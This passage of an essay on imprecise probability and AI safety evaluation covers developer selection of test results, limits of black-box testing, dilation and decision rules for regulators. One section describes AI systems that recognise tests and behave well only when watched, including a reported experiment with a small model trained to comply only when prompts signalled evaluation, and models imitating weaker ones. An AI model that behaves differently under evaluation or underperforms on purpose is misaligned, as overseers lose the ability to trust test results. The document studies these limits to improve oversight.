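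Registering the rule in advance makes it harder for a developer to move the threshold after seeing the results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, asks developers to state which results would have significantly changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also state whether they registered that interpretation in advance, either publicly or with a credible third party. But a developer that has already tried the tests in private could register only the ones its system passes, so the overseer should supply new tests.

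None of these rules helps if an unsafe system recognises every test and passes as often as a safe one. The rule that requires ten passes out of ten would approve that system 60 percent of the time, and Wald's rule would eventually approve it almost every time.

### What testing behaviour cannot establish

The strength of the evidence from a clean result also depends on how rare the harm is. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much evidence evaluators get when they try to provoke harmful output and fail. If 520 independent prompts produce no harm, the evaluator can say with 95 percent confidence that the harm rate on such prompts is below 0.57 percent. To get evidence of at least 10 to 1 that a developer has halved the harm rate, the evaluator needs 458 prompts without harm if the original rate was 1 percent, 4,602 if it was 0.1 percent, and 46,049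 if it was 0.01 percent. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so a clean run provides a good deal of evidence about common harms but very little about rare, catastrophic ones.

Even these claims cover only prompts like those in the test. Kaur points out that a clean result puts no upper limit on the harm rate in deployment unless the evaluator assumes some link between the test prompts and the deployment prompts. All the harm might come from prompts that are common in deployment but rare in the test.

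Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong an evaluator can be when they see only a system's inputs and outputs, and the test inputs differ from those in deployment. Suppose a fault appears on one test input in 1,000 but on half the inputs in deployment, and causes harm every time. On all other inputs, the faulty system behaves exactly like a safe one. After 100 random tests, there is a 90 percent chance that the fault has not appeared. Srivastava's theorem implies that any method of estimating the harm rate in deployment from those tests must be wrong by at least 11 percentage points on average for one of the two systems. An evaluator would need 2,996 tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault once. This can happen without deception, as in one of Srivastava's examples, where a developer rarely tests a self-driving car in snow but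 a customer in a snowy region drives it every day.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a result that more tests of the same kind cannot overcome. It has three assumptions:

- The evaluator sees behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
- The system's behaviour may depend on signs that it is in a test.
- Two possible systems exist that behave identically in every tested situation but differently elsewhere.

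No test of behaviour in those situations can then tell the two systems apart. This conclusion depends mostly on the third assumption, which already supposes that a matching pair exists. To show that such a pair can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model that complied perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and behaved differently when equivalent prompts lacked the signal. A more encouraging related result is that the less information a system has about whether it is in a test, the less its behaviour can differ between tests and deployment.

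*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) argues that a test can show that a model draws a distinction, but that it can't show the model lacks one unless the model cooperates. Similarly, a person with full colour vision can pretend to be colour-blind, but a colour-blind person cannot reliably name colours they can't tell apart. A model that can perfectly imitate a weaker one will pass as the weaker one however hard the questions are. Mahran assumes that a model's reply depends only on what it perceives in the current input and that it remembers nothing between tests, so the theorems do not directly cover agents with memory. Within those limits, behaviour alone can support a claim that a model did something, but a claim that it cannot do something also requires the assumption that it was trying.

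These results are good reasons to distrust a statement such as "the tests prove that the system is safe", but weaker reasons to report no probability. Srivastava built worst-case models and does not suggest that typical models resemble them, and Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as a conditional limit rather than a universal impossibility. An overseer who thinks such systems are uncommon can still become more confident after ten passes. How much more confident depends on how uncommon they are, which the theorems do not cover.

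### Who turns the claim into a decision?

Someone still has to approve or reject the system. Kaur shows what that takes. If approving an unsafe system is *L* times as costly as an unnecessary delay, then approval makes sense only when

likelihood ratio for safety ≥ *L* × prior odds that the system is unsafe

Suppose *L* is 100. A regulator who starts with even odds needs a ratio of 100 to approve, so would refuse after ten passes with a complete log, which give a ratio of 99. A regulator whose prior probability of safety is 0.9 needs only about 11 and would approve, while one whose prior is 0.1 needs 900 and would refuse. If the regulator with the 0.9 prior also thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the developer searched for passes, the ratio drops to 6 and that regulator should refuse too. All of them could have received the same limited claim. To act on it, they had to supply a prior,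 a value for *L* and an opinion about selection, which together amount to the probability that the evaluator declined to give.

Defenders of limited claims can reply that this is the right division of labour. Neyman and Pearson left the balance between the two kinds of error to the investigator, because it depends on the consequences. They compared it to deciding how many judges' votes should convict a prisoner, where it matters whether the punishment is death or a fine. A hospital and a games company could reasonably use the same audit to reach opposite decisions about the same model. An evaluator who reported "0.9 safe" would have built a prior into the answer, and readers with a different prior would have to work backwards to remove it.

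This argument is convincing for costs, mostly convincing for priors, and less convincing for selection, because how a developer chose its results is a question of fact, and the evaluator often knows more about it than the person deciding. METR's staff read material that Anthropic removed from the public version of its report. If evaluators in that position report only what the tests showed, someone with less information has to make the hardest judgement.

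Readers may also ignore the conditions attached to a claim, as people in López-Pérez and colleagues' urn experiment ignored the missing draws. They might treat "ten passes, number of tests unknown" as if it described a complete log.

The evaluator can reduce that risk without choosing a prior by reporting the likelihood ratio under each selection rule they could not exclude. The ratio is 99 if the developer reported every test and 1 if it searched until it had ten passes. A regulator with even prior odds can convert those two figures into a probability range of 0.5 to 0.99.

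## Whether learning can make a range wider

Before reading the report, the overseer in the testing example gives the system a probability of exactly 0.5 of being safe. Afterwards their probability is a range from 0.5 to 0.99, so the extra evidence has made their opinion less definite. Sometimes an overseer can tell in advance that this will happen whatever the report contains, as the player can in the Monty Hall puzzle. This is called *dilation*, and it is the best-known objection to stating beliefs as ranges.

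### White's coin

The philosopher Roger White published a much-discussed example in 2010. In a version with invented details, Ann has no idea whether a certain village has more than 500 inhabitants, but Ben knows. Ben paints over both faces of a fair coin and writes "more than 500" on one and "500 or fewer" on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. Ann can't see which side is heads. He tosses the coin, and it lands with "more than 500" facing up. How probable is it that the coin landed heads?

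Before the toss, the answer was 1/2. Now Ann knows that the coin landed heads if the village has more than 500 inhabitants and tails if it doesn't, so she has to give "heads" and "more than 500" the same probability. Let *c* be the probability she gave to "more than 500" before the toss. Then she should have expected

- heads, with "more than 500" facing up, with probability *c* × 1/2
- tails, with "more than 500" facing up, with probability (1 − *c*) × 1/2

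These add up to 1/2, so the probability of heads, given the face she sees, is *c*. If the other face had come up, it would have been 1 − *c*.

If Ann's *c* was exactly 1/2, her probability of heads stays at 1/2. But if her range for *c* was 0.1 to 0.9, her probability of heads widens from exactly 1/2 to that same range, whichever face comes up. If her range was 0 to 1, she ends up with no opinion about whether a coin she knows to be fair landed heads.

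White thinks this is absurd. The face that came up was equally likely whatever the size of the village, so the toss gives Ann no information about the village. It also seems to give her none about whether the coin landed heads, since she can't tell which side is which. So neither probability should change. But they now have to be equal, which is possible only if *c* was 1/2 from the start. White concludes that Ann should have had a single probability all along.

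### When dilation happens

The statisticians Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman made the first systematic study of dilation in 1993. In the strict form of their definition, an experiment dilates a hypothesis if, for every result the experiment could have,

lowest probability given the result < lowest probability before ≤ highest probability before < highest probability given the result

In a later paper, *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994) describe this as a uniform loss of precision.

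Dilation requires every possible result to widen the range. If the only possible selection rules are full reporting of ten tests and an unlimited search, ten passes widen the overseer's range. But a log with nine passes and one failure can only have come from full reporting, so it gives a single posterior of 0.89. The overseer can't know in advance that their range will widen, so this is not dilation.

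Seidenfeld and Wasserman also proved that dilation requires members of the credal set to disagree about whether each result supports the hypothesis. Each result must be evidence against the hypothesis under the member that ends up with the lowest probability, and evidence for it under the member that ends up with the highest. This follows almost directly from the definition of dilation, since the lowest posterior is below every prior in the set and the highest is above every prior.

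In Ann's case, the face "more than 500" is evidence against heads under the member with *c* = 0.1 and evidence for heads under the member with *c* = 0.9. If her range for *c* had been 0.6 to 0.9, the face would have been evidence for heads under every member, and her probability of heads would have risen from 1/2 to a range of 0.6 to 0.9. If the face and the toss had been unrelated under every member, her probability of heads would have stayed at 1/2.

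### Reports with an unknown selection rule

An unknown selection rule can produce the same disagreement. In *Demystifying Dilation*, Pedersen and Wheeler describe a coin thick enough to land on its edge. It lands black side up or white side up with probability 0.3 each, and on its edge with probability 0.4. If it lands with a coloured side up, someone truthfully announces the colour. If it lands on its edge, they still announce black or white, but nobody else knows how they choose.

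Suppose they announce black for a share *x* of the edge landings. After hearing "black", a listener should give the edge a probability of

0.4*x* ÷ (0.3 + 0.4*x*)

This is 0 if *x* is 0 and about 0.57 if *x* is 1. Hearing "white" swaps these two values. Either announcement therefore widens the probability that the coin landed on its edge from exactly 0.4 to a range from 0 to about 0.57. An evaluator who has to label every system "pass" or "fail" makes a similar choice about borderline results. Readers who don't know how the evaluator makes that choice will be less sure whether a given system was borderline after seeing its label than they were before.

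Learning of the ten passes can also widen the range of probabilities that the system is safe. Suppose any developer can collect ten passes by searching for them, so having a list is no evidence of safety. Each developer either publishes its list or stays silent. Perhaps 90 percent of developers with safe systems publish and only 10 percent of those with unsafe systems do, because the rest fear an investigation. Or perhaps the percentages are reversed, because developers with unsafe systems have more need to reassure people.

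If developers of safe systems are the ones who usually publish, the posterior probability that the system is safe is 0.9 after publication and 0.1 after silence. If developers of unsafe systems are the ones who usually publish, these two probabilities are swapped. An overseer who starts at exactly 0.5 and can't rule out either pattern ends up with a range from 0.1 to 0.9, whether or not the developer publishes.

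### Paying to avoid evidence

Critics find this irrational for two reasons, the first being that the overseer can foresee it. People should normally defer to someone who has all their evidence and more, and the overseer's future self is such a person. If the overseer knows that tomorrow they will have a range from 0.1 to 0.9, it is hard to see why they should not adopt it today. But by the same reasoning, Ann would have to give up her probability of 1/2 for a fair coin before anyone had tossed it. Eva and Stern, in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, describe this as a conflict between the widely accepted principles that people should match their probabilities to chances they know and that they should defer to their better-informed future selves.

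The other complaint concerns decisions. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone with a single probability for everything, who updates by Bayes' rule and chooses the action with the highest expected value, never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. In words,

average, over the possible results, of the value of the best action given each result ≥ value of the best single action chosen without the result

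Good's theorem holds because a person who has seen the result can still choose the action they would have chosen without it, or switch if another action looks better. The theorem is about averages, so a particular piece of evidence can still lead to a worse choice.

*Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) illustrates the theorem with two urns. Urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y holds ten white ones. A fair coin toss decides which urn a marble is drawn from. A bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. A person who didn't know which urn was chosen would take the bet, because its expected value is 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. If they could learn the urn first, they would bet only if it was X, and the expected value would rise to 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.

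Now suppose that the two urns hold ten marbles each, ten black and ten white in total, but nobody knows how the colors are divided between the urns. The probability of black is still exactly 1/2, and the bet's expected value is still 1. But once the person learns which urn the marble came from, the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 1, and the expected value anything from −1 to 3.

A person who follows a *worst-case rule* judges each action by its lowest expected value across the credal set. They would refuse the bet after learning which urn it was, and end up with 0. They can foresee this, so they would pay any fee below 1 to bet without finding out. Stewart and Nielsen (2022) mention in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities* that other philosophers have called such a payment "negative tuition".

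The same payoffs can apply to the overseer. Suppose the payoff is 3 for approving a safe system, −1 for approving an unsafe one and 0 for rejecting a system. If the probability that the system is safe is 0.5, approval has an average payoff of 1. The average is 2.6 at a probability of 0.9 and −0.6 at 0.1. The next table shows what happens if the overseer waits to see whether the developer publishes.

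| What the overseer believes about developers | Posterior after publication | Posterior after silence | Average value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those with safe systems usually publish | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Those with unsafe systems usually publish | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Either habit is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Either habit is possible, and the overseer uses the worst-case rule | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0 |

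An overseer who knew the developers' habits would gain 0.3 by waiting. One who thought the two habits equally likely would neither gain nor lose. The worst-case overseer always rejects after waiting, because the lowest expected value of approval is −0.6. That overseer therefore loses the average value of 1 that approving every system would have brought.

This depends on the payoffs. If approving an unsafe system had a payoff of -3 and approving a safe one had a payoff of only 1, the worst-case overseer would reject the system at either a probability of 0.5 or a range of 0.1 to 0.9, so they would lose nothing from dilation.

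### Whether the fault lies in the range or in the decision rule

Bradley and Steele present the problem as three claims that can't all be true: paying to avoid free evidence is irrational, having imprecise beliefs is rational, and every plausible decision rule for imprecise beliefs permits paying to avoid free evidence. A critic of ranges accepts the first and third claims and concludes that imprecise beliefs are irrational.

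Bradley and Steele answer that a rule can sanction paying to avoid free evidence either by requiring it or by merely allowing it. The worst-case rule sometimes requires it. A more permissive rule allows any option unless another option is better according to every member of the credal set. Bradley and Steele prove that this rule never requires anyone to pay to avoid free evidence, although it sometimes allows them to. They prefer permissive rules for that reason.

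In the overseer's case, waiting and then approving whatever the developer does is worth 1 on average under both habits, which is better than paying a fee to approve at once. The permissive rule allows this plan, but it also allows the overseer to reject after seeing what the developer does. An overseer who foresees that they might reject therefore can't count on an average of 1.

This defence is partial because people with ranges no longer have to pay to avoid evidence, but they still may. A regulator who wants a definite answer may not find that much of an improvement. The defence does show that the loss in the last row of the table comes from combining a wide range with a very cautious way of choosing. In *Trust the Evidence*, Molinari (2023) finds another sense in which people with ranges still value evidence. If their credal set meets a technical condition, they defer to their informed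 selves according to a principle designed for imprecise beliefs, even when Good's theorem fails for them.

### What the evidence really shows

The philosopher James Joyce denies that anything has gone wrong with Ann's beliefs. White assumes that the face gives Ann no information about whether the coin landed heads. Joyce replies that the face is highly relevant to heads, even if Ann knows nothing about the village.

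Suppose Ann's only evidence about the village's size were that 90 percent of villages in the area have more than 500 inhabitants. Then *c* would be 0.9, and on seeing "more than 500" she should raise her probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.9. White would presumably agree. If she knew that only 10 percent did, she should lower it to 0.1. Seeing the face should change her probability for every known value of *c* except 1/2, so her ignorance of *c* is a poor reason to stay at 1/2. If she stays there, she is treating the two sizes of village as equally likely, which she lacked the evidence to judge.

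The wider range also makes Ann's belief look worse than it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns that the lowest and highest probabilities leave out part of what a credal set represents. After the toss, every member of Ann's set gives "heads" and "more than 500" the same probability. If she later finds a reason to put the probability of a large village at 0.7, she can put the probability of heads at 0.7 too, which she could not have done before the toss.

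Stewart and Nielsen show that dilation need not increase the overall disagreement within a credal set. They take a set with two members, one giving 0.1 and the other 0.9 to some event, and measure the largest difference between them on any question. In a case with the same structure as Ann's, that difference is 0.8 both before and after the toss. The two members already disagreed about the village by 0.8, and after the toss they also disagree about the coin. In *Dilation and Informativeness* (2022), Bradley, who wrote about free evidence with Steele, tries several ways of measuring how informative a credal set is. He concludes that the complaint that dilation leaves people "less informed" does not hold up.

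### Independence and what it rules out

Pedersen and Wheeler accept part of White's intuition. In their version, someone tosses two coins, one fair and one of unknown bias, and announces only whether they match. Given a match, the probability that the fair coin landed heads equals the other coin's unknown probability of heads, so this has the same structure as White's example.

Pedersen and Wheeler distinguish two ideas that are equivalent for someone with a single probability. Two events are *stochastically independent* if they are unrelated under every member of the credal set. One event is *epistemically irrelevant* to another if learning whether it happened leaves the lowest and highest probabilities of the other unchanged. With credal sets, one event can be irrelevant to another even when the second is relevant to the first. Pedersen and Wheeler therefore think a person can consistently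 say that the announcement and the fair coin are related but that the announcement should leave their estimate for the fair coin at 1/2.

The argument for this uses a bet. Each time the coins match, a person bets at even odds on whether both are heads or both are tails, tossing another fair coin to decide which to bet on. On average they break even, whatever the mystery coin's bias. If they chose in any other way, an opponent who knew this could pick a bias that made them lose on average.

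The bet shows that a person can protect themselves by choosing at random. It is weaker evidence that 1/2 is the right probability for heads, because the extra toss produces the break-even result. Someone who believed heads had probability 1/2 would see no harm in betting on heads every time, and would lose steadily if the mystery coin favoured tails. Joyce's answer therefore seems better for White's coin, though the two sides disagree less than the tone of the literature suggests.

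Pedersen and Wheeler limit this defence of 1/2 to some cases. In another example, someone tosses a fair coin and then produces a second result that may depend on the first in an unknown way. It could always match the first or always differ from it. Learning that the second result was heads widens the probability that the first was heads from exactly 1/2 to a range from 0 to 1. They consider this widening reasonable and see "not a shred of evidence" for ignoring the second result. A report from someone who knows the truth and chooses what to disclose is like the second result, because it may also depend on the truth in an unknown way.

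### Losing an opinion without using ranges

Eva and Stern show that it is difficult to avoid dilation by expressing uncertainty in some way other than ranges. They consider people who assign no probabilities and only compare claims. Such a person might, for instance, be more confident in one claim than in another, be equally confident in both, or have no view about how the two compare.

One of their coins is fair. The other has a black side and a grey side, and nobody has any evidence about its bias. A person should be equally confident in heads and tails but have no view about black compared with grey. Someone tosses both coins and announces that the results were either heads with black or tails with grey. Can the person remain equally confident in heads and tails? The argument that they can't has four steps:

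1. They would need to have been equally confident, before the announcement, in "heads and black" and "tails and grey".
2. "Heads and black" is the case in which heads occurs without grey, and "tails and grey" is the case in which grey occurs without heads. If these are equally credible, then heads and grey are equally credible.
3. By the same reasoning, tails and black are equally credible.
4. Heads and tails are equally credible, so black and grey must be too. But the person had no view about that.

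They must therefore stop being equally confident in heads and tails. The same happens if the announcement is that heads came with grey or tails with black. The argument relies on only one weak rule for comparing claims and another for updating. Eva and Stern find that dropping the rule used in steps 2 and 3 leads to a similar problem elsewhere.

Eva and Stern see three serious solutions but don't choose between them. A person can stop matching their confidence to known chances, stop suspending judgement when they have no evidence, or stop always deferring to their future self. White's solution is to stop suspending judgement, which requires an overseer to say that an unknown selection rule is as good as a known fair one. It is easier for an overseer to accept not always deferring to their future self, because they can still explain that their opinion will become vaguer because they will know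 what the developer did but not why.

### Dropping members that predicted badly

In *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation*, Bradley and Steele examined whether a different updating rule, or a restriction on which credal sets are reasonable, could prevent dilation. The standard rule updates every member of a credal set regardless of how well each one predicted the evidence, so a member that gave the evidence a very low probability counts as much afterwards as one that gave it a high probability.

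*Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2015) compares the standard rule with *maximum likelihood updating*, which keeps only the distributions in the credal set that gave the evidence the highest probability. In one example, an urn holds red, blue and yellow balls in unknown proportions, and the credal set contains three distributions and all their weighted averages. Someone draws a ball and reveals that it is not yellow.

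| Red, blue, yellow | Probability of "not yellow" | Probability of red afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.9 | 1/2 |
| 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.8 | 3/4 |
| 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 | 0.4 | 1/4 |

Updating every member gives a range from 1/4 to 3/4 for red. Maximum likelihood updating keeps only the distribution in the top row, so it gives exactly 1/2. That seems too strict, because the one in the middle row gave the evidence almost as high a probability. Kovach proposes choosing a threshold between 0 and 1 and keeping every member that gave the evidence at least that fraction of the highest probability any member gave it. With a threshold of 1/2, the range for red is 0.3 to 0.75, and with a threshold of about 0.72 it is 0.42 to 0.75.

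None of this helps with White's coin, because every member of Ann's set gave the face that came up a probability of exactly 1/2, so no threshold removes any of them. It also doesn't help with the developer who publishes or stays silent, because with a prior of 0.5 we would expect half of developers to publish under either habit.

For the ten passes, dropping members from the set narrows the range. Updating every member gives a posterior of 0.5 to 0.99. The passes are more than three times as probable under an unlimited search as under full reporting, so maximum likelihood updating discards full reporting and gives exactly 0.5. With a threshold of 1/2 and mixtures of the two rules in the set, the posterior is 0.5 to 0.71.

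The answer of 0.5 is cautious, but for a bad reason. For any report, there is a possible selection rule under which the reporter would have made it whatever the truth was. That rule predicts the report perfectly and makes it useless as evidence. If the credal set includes every such rule, an overseer who keeps only the rules that best predict the report will always return to their prior. Their range will never dilate, but they will also never learn anything from a report, even one from an honest developer with a safe system.

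The method can also lead the overseer to trust the developer too much, especially when the developer controls the order of its reports. Suppose the overseer thinks the developer might be *open* or *mixed*. An open developer always reports all ten tests. A mixed developer does this for a random half of its systems and, for the other half, searches for ten passes. The developer reports eight passes and two failures for system A, and ten passes for system B.

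The log with failures is twice as probable from an open developer as from a mixed one. Ten passes are about twice as probable from a mixed developer. If the overseer keeps only the best predictor after each report, then

- when A comes first, they conclude that the developer is open and give system B a posterior of 0.99
- when B comes first, they conclude that the developer is mixed and give system B a posterior of 0.61, and the later report on A can't bring the open habit back

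Updating every member gives system B a range from 0.61 to 0.99 in both orders. Kovach proves that this is the only version of the threshold rule guaranteed to be unaffected by order. Under other versions, order can change the result, so a developer that wanted full credit for ten passes could begin by being frank about a system that mattered less.

Kovach suggests that people might use a lower threshold for sources they consider less reliable, which would make them slower to discard members. This reasoning supports a threshold at or near zero when the reporter chose the evidence. The overseer would still discard any selection rule that could not have produced the report.

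### Which widening to accept

Some dilation comes from a badly built credal set. Suppose the overseer picks by lottery which half of the developer's test results to read, and the developer can't influence the draw. Every member of the set should then treat the draw as independent of whether the system is safe. If learning which half was picked widens the range, the set includes members that contradict what the overseer knows about the draw, and the overseer should remove them. Pedersen and Wheeler call this *improper* dilation.

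A range should not widen without new evidence, either. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield argue in *Dilating and contracting arbitrarily* that this is always irrational. They imagine Delia, whose evidence supports a probability of 0.1 for intelligent life on other planets but who would enjoy believing in it. Without learning anything, she moves from 0.1 to a range from 0 to 1, and then to 0.9. An overseer who widened a range because a decision was unwelcome, and later narrowed it around a more convenient number, would be doing the same. To prevent this, an overseer whose range has widened should be able to name the report and the selection rules that caused the widening.

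When the developer knows more than the overseer and could have made either report, the wider range is correct. In the publishing example, 0.5 was the share of safe systems among all those that developers submit. Once a developer publishes, the overseer is judging a system from the smaller group whose developers chose to publish. The share of safe systems in that group is either 0.9 or 0.1, and the overseer does not know which. An overseer who kept 0.5 would be assuming that the decision to publish had nothing to do with safety.

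More reports of the same kind may not narrow the range. In *Divisive conditioning* (1997), Herron, Seidenfeld and Wasserman show that in some statistical models dilation persists even as the data grow without limit. Similarly, in the publishing example, both habits lead half of developers to publish, so a thousand more decisions to publish or stay silent would not distinguish them. An overseer in this position can report both 0.5 for submitted systems in general and 0.1 to 0.9 for this one, where the range is wide because nobody outside the company knows why it published.

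## How to act on a range

A regulator with a single probability can choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the option's average value across the possible cases, weighted by their probabilities. With a range of probabilities, each option has a range of expected values, and these ranges often overlap. The regulator then needs a *decision rule*, which determines what a person may or must choose, given a credal set and the value of each outcome.

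### One system, three options

Suppose the regulator in the testing example can hold the system back, allow a restricted release to a few vetted users, or allow a full release. Holding back is worth 0. A restricted release is worth 0.5 if the system is safe and −2 if it is unsafe. A full release is worth 1 if the system is safe and −20 if it is unsafe. If *p* is the probability that the system is safe, then

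- restricted release has an expected value of 0.5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 2.5*p* − 2
- full release has an expected value of *p* − 20(1 − *p*) = 21*p* − 20

A regulator with a single probability should withhold release if that probability is below 0.8, choose a restricted release if it is between 0.8 and about 0.973, and choose a full release if it is higher. The posterior of 0.86, which came from trusting the developer 90 percent, leads to a restricted release.

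An overseer who cannot rule out an unlimited search for passes reports a range of 0.50 to 0.99 instead, which narrows to 0.92 to 0.99 if the overseer can rule out that more than twelve tests were run. The value of each kind of release rises steadily with *p*, so its lowest and highest values are at the ends of each range.

| Option | Value at *p* = 0.50 | Value at *p* = 0.92 | Value at *p* = 0.99 |
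|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted release | −0.75 | 0.30 | 0.475 |
| Full release | −9.50 | −0.68 | 0.79 |

### Rules that choose one option

In the formulas below, E(*a*) is the expected value of option *a* at a given *p*. The minimum and maximum are over every *p* in the range.

The worst-case rule, which theorists call Γ-maximin (gamma-maximin), is

choose the option with the highest min E(*a*)

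On the range 0.50 to 0.99, the three minimums are 0, −0.75 and −9.5, so the regulator holds back. On 0.92 to 0.99 they are 0, 0.30 and −0.68, so the regulator chooses a restricted release. In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule its best-known foundation, a list of conditions on a person's preferences that hold exactly when the person chooses this way. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) describes the rule as the best strategy against an opponent who picks the distribution to minimise the chooser's gain. A developer isn't quite such an opponent, because it wants approval and may have nothing to gain from the regulator's losses. The lower end of the range also determines the choice on its own, so the regulator holds back if an unlimited search is possible, even if it is very unlikely.

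The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed mixing the worst and best cases, with a weight α between 0 and 1 on the worst:

choose the option with the highest α × min E(*a*) + (1 − α) × max E(*a*)

With a range of 0.50 to 0.99, the regulator chooses a full release if α is below about 0.03, a restricted release if it is between 0.03 and 0.39, and no release if it is higher. This rule avoids complete pessimism, but no evidence could determine what α should be. In this example, choosing α also amounts to choosing a single probability of 0.99 − 0.49α, because both kinds of release do best at the same end of the range. A regulator who gives the two ends equal weight acts as if the probability were 0.745.

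The third approach minimises regret. An option's regret at a given *p* is the difference between its expected value and that of the best option at that *p*. The rule is

choose the option with the smallest max [E(best option) − E(*a*)]

Holding back has a maximum regret of 0.79, because a full release would be worth that much at *p* = 0.99. A restricted release has a maximum regret of 0.75, at *p* = 0.50, where holding back would be better. A full release has a maximum regret of 9.5. The regulator chooses the restricted release because its maximum regret is the smallest, though only by a narrow margin. Leonard Savage proposed this rule in 1951, and the economist Charles Manski has defended it for public policy because it counts missed benefits as well as harms. Its drawback is that the choice between two options can depend on a third, even one with a far larger maximum regret. If a full release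 were not available, the maximum regret of holding back would fall to 0.475, and the regulator would hold back.

### Rules that only exclude options

Other rules allow the regulator to choose any option that the range does not clearly count against. Isaac Levi's rule, *E-admissibility*, permits an option if it is the best one under at least one distribution:

permit *a* if, for some *p*, E(*a*) ≥ E(*b*) for every option *b*

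Peter Walley's rule, *maximality*, excludes an option only if one particular alternative is better under every distribution:

permit *a* if, for every option *b*, there is some *p* at which E(*a*) ≥ E(*b*)

*Interval dominance* compares only the ends of the ranges of expected values. It excludes an option if the worst case of some alternative is better than the option's best case:

permit *a* if max E(*a*) ≥ min E(*b*) for every option *b*

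If the probability range is 0.50 to 0.99, all three rules allow all three options. If the range narrows to 0.92 to 0.99, none of the rules allows holding back, because a restricted release is always worth at least 0.30.

The rules differ in other cases. Troffaes gives an example with a coin whose probability of heads is between 0.28 and 0.70. The available bets include one that pays 4 on tails, one that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and one that pays 2.35 either way. E-admissibility excludes the certain 2.35 because, whatever the probability of heads, one of the other two bets has an expected value of at least 2.4. Maximality permits it because neither of the other bets is better at every probability, and the worst-case rule selects it. A person could get an expected value of 2.4, however the coin is biased, by choosing at random between the other two bets, with a 20 percent chance of the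 first and an 80 percent chance of the second. Troffaes counts this in favour of E-admissibility.

Interval dominance is the most lenient of the three. Suppose a full release could come with a pointless fee of 0.1. The version with the fee is worse at every *p*, but on 0.50 to 0.99 its best case, 0.69, is above the worst case of every other option, so interval dominance permits it. The rule needs 2*n* calculations for *n* options, while maximality needs *n*² − *n*, so Troffaes suggests using interval dominance as a quick first filter.

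| Rule | On 0.50 to 0.99 | On 0.92 to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | Hold back | Restricted release |
| Equal weight on worst and best | Hold back | Restricted release |
| Smallest worst regret | Restricted release | Restricted release |
| E-admissibility, maximality, interval dominance | Any of the three | Restricted or full release |

Two regulators who receive the report "0.50 to 0.99" and agree about the value of every outcome could still choose differently if they use different decision rules. An overseer who wants a range to guide action should say which rule it is meant for, or show which choice follows from each rule. But none of the rules in the table leads to holding back on the narrower range. In this case, finding out whether the developer ran more than twelve tests may be more useful than arguing about decision rules.

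### Elga's two bets

The best-known argument against acting on ranges concerns decisions made one after another. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone whose probability for a claim H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. They know that they will be offered two bets in quick succession:

- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

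The person learns nothing between the two offers and cares only about money. Taking both bets guarantees a profit of $5, so Elga thinks it is plainly irrational to refuse both. Someone with a single probability would take at least one, because bet A is worth taking if the probability of H is below 0.6, and bet B if it is above 0.4. With the range, bet A has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and bet B between −$7.50 and $10. If the person considers each bet separately, E-admissibility and maximality allow them to refuse both.

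A regulator who puts the probability that an AI system is safe between 0.50 and 0.99 could make the same mistake. Suppose they first decide whether to pay for a fallback, which costs 2 and saves 8 if the system turns out to be unsafe. They then decide whether to connect the system to a public service, which gains 3 if it is safe and loses 5 if it is not. Doing both gains 1 whether or not the system is safe. But the expected value of the fallback alone is between −1.92 and 2, and that of connecting the system alone is between −1 and 2.92, so the regulator may decline both and miss the guaranteed gain.

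Elga considers several ways to forbid refusing both bets while keeping ranges. People could bet according to the midpoint of their range, but if the evidence is too weak to support an exact probability, it would be odd for it to support exact betting odds. Or refusing bet A could narrow the person's range to between 0.6 and 0.8, so that they would then accept bet B. But by that reasoning, putting on a rain poncho would have to make someone more confident that it was going to rain. A third rule would require anyone who refuses bet A to plan to accept bet B. Elga replies that a person who had only ever been offered bet B would be free to refuse it. Refusing bet B has the same consequences for both people, so if they care only about money, having refused bet A should make no difference.

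Elga also claimed that the worst-case rule can allow someone to refuse both bets. Several philosophers replied that it does not, and Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, agreed. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, sets out the calculation, which starts from the second bet:

1. If the person has taken bet A, then taking bet B guarantees $5, while refusing it leaves them with bet A alone, which has a worst-case value of −$5. They will take bet B.
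2. If the person has refused bet A, then bet B alone has a worst-case value of −$7.50. They will refuse it.
3. When offered bet A, they can foresee all this. They are really choosing between a certain $5 and nothing, so they take bet A.

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, makes the related criticism that Elga's calculation leaves out how the value of one bet depends on how likely the person is to take the other. Chandler also shows that at least one well-known rule for acting on ranges satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle, although the most permissive rules violate even that.

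Mahtani doubts that looking ahead is enough to defend ranges, because it works only if people can predict their own choices, and Mahtani argues that people who use ranges will bet in an unstable way. This objection seems weaker against a regulator, which can publish its decision rule and follow it, than against a person whose choices depend on their mood.

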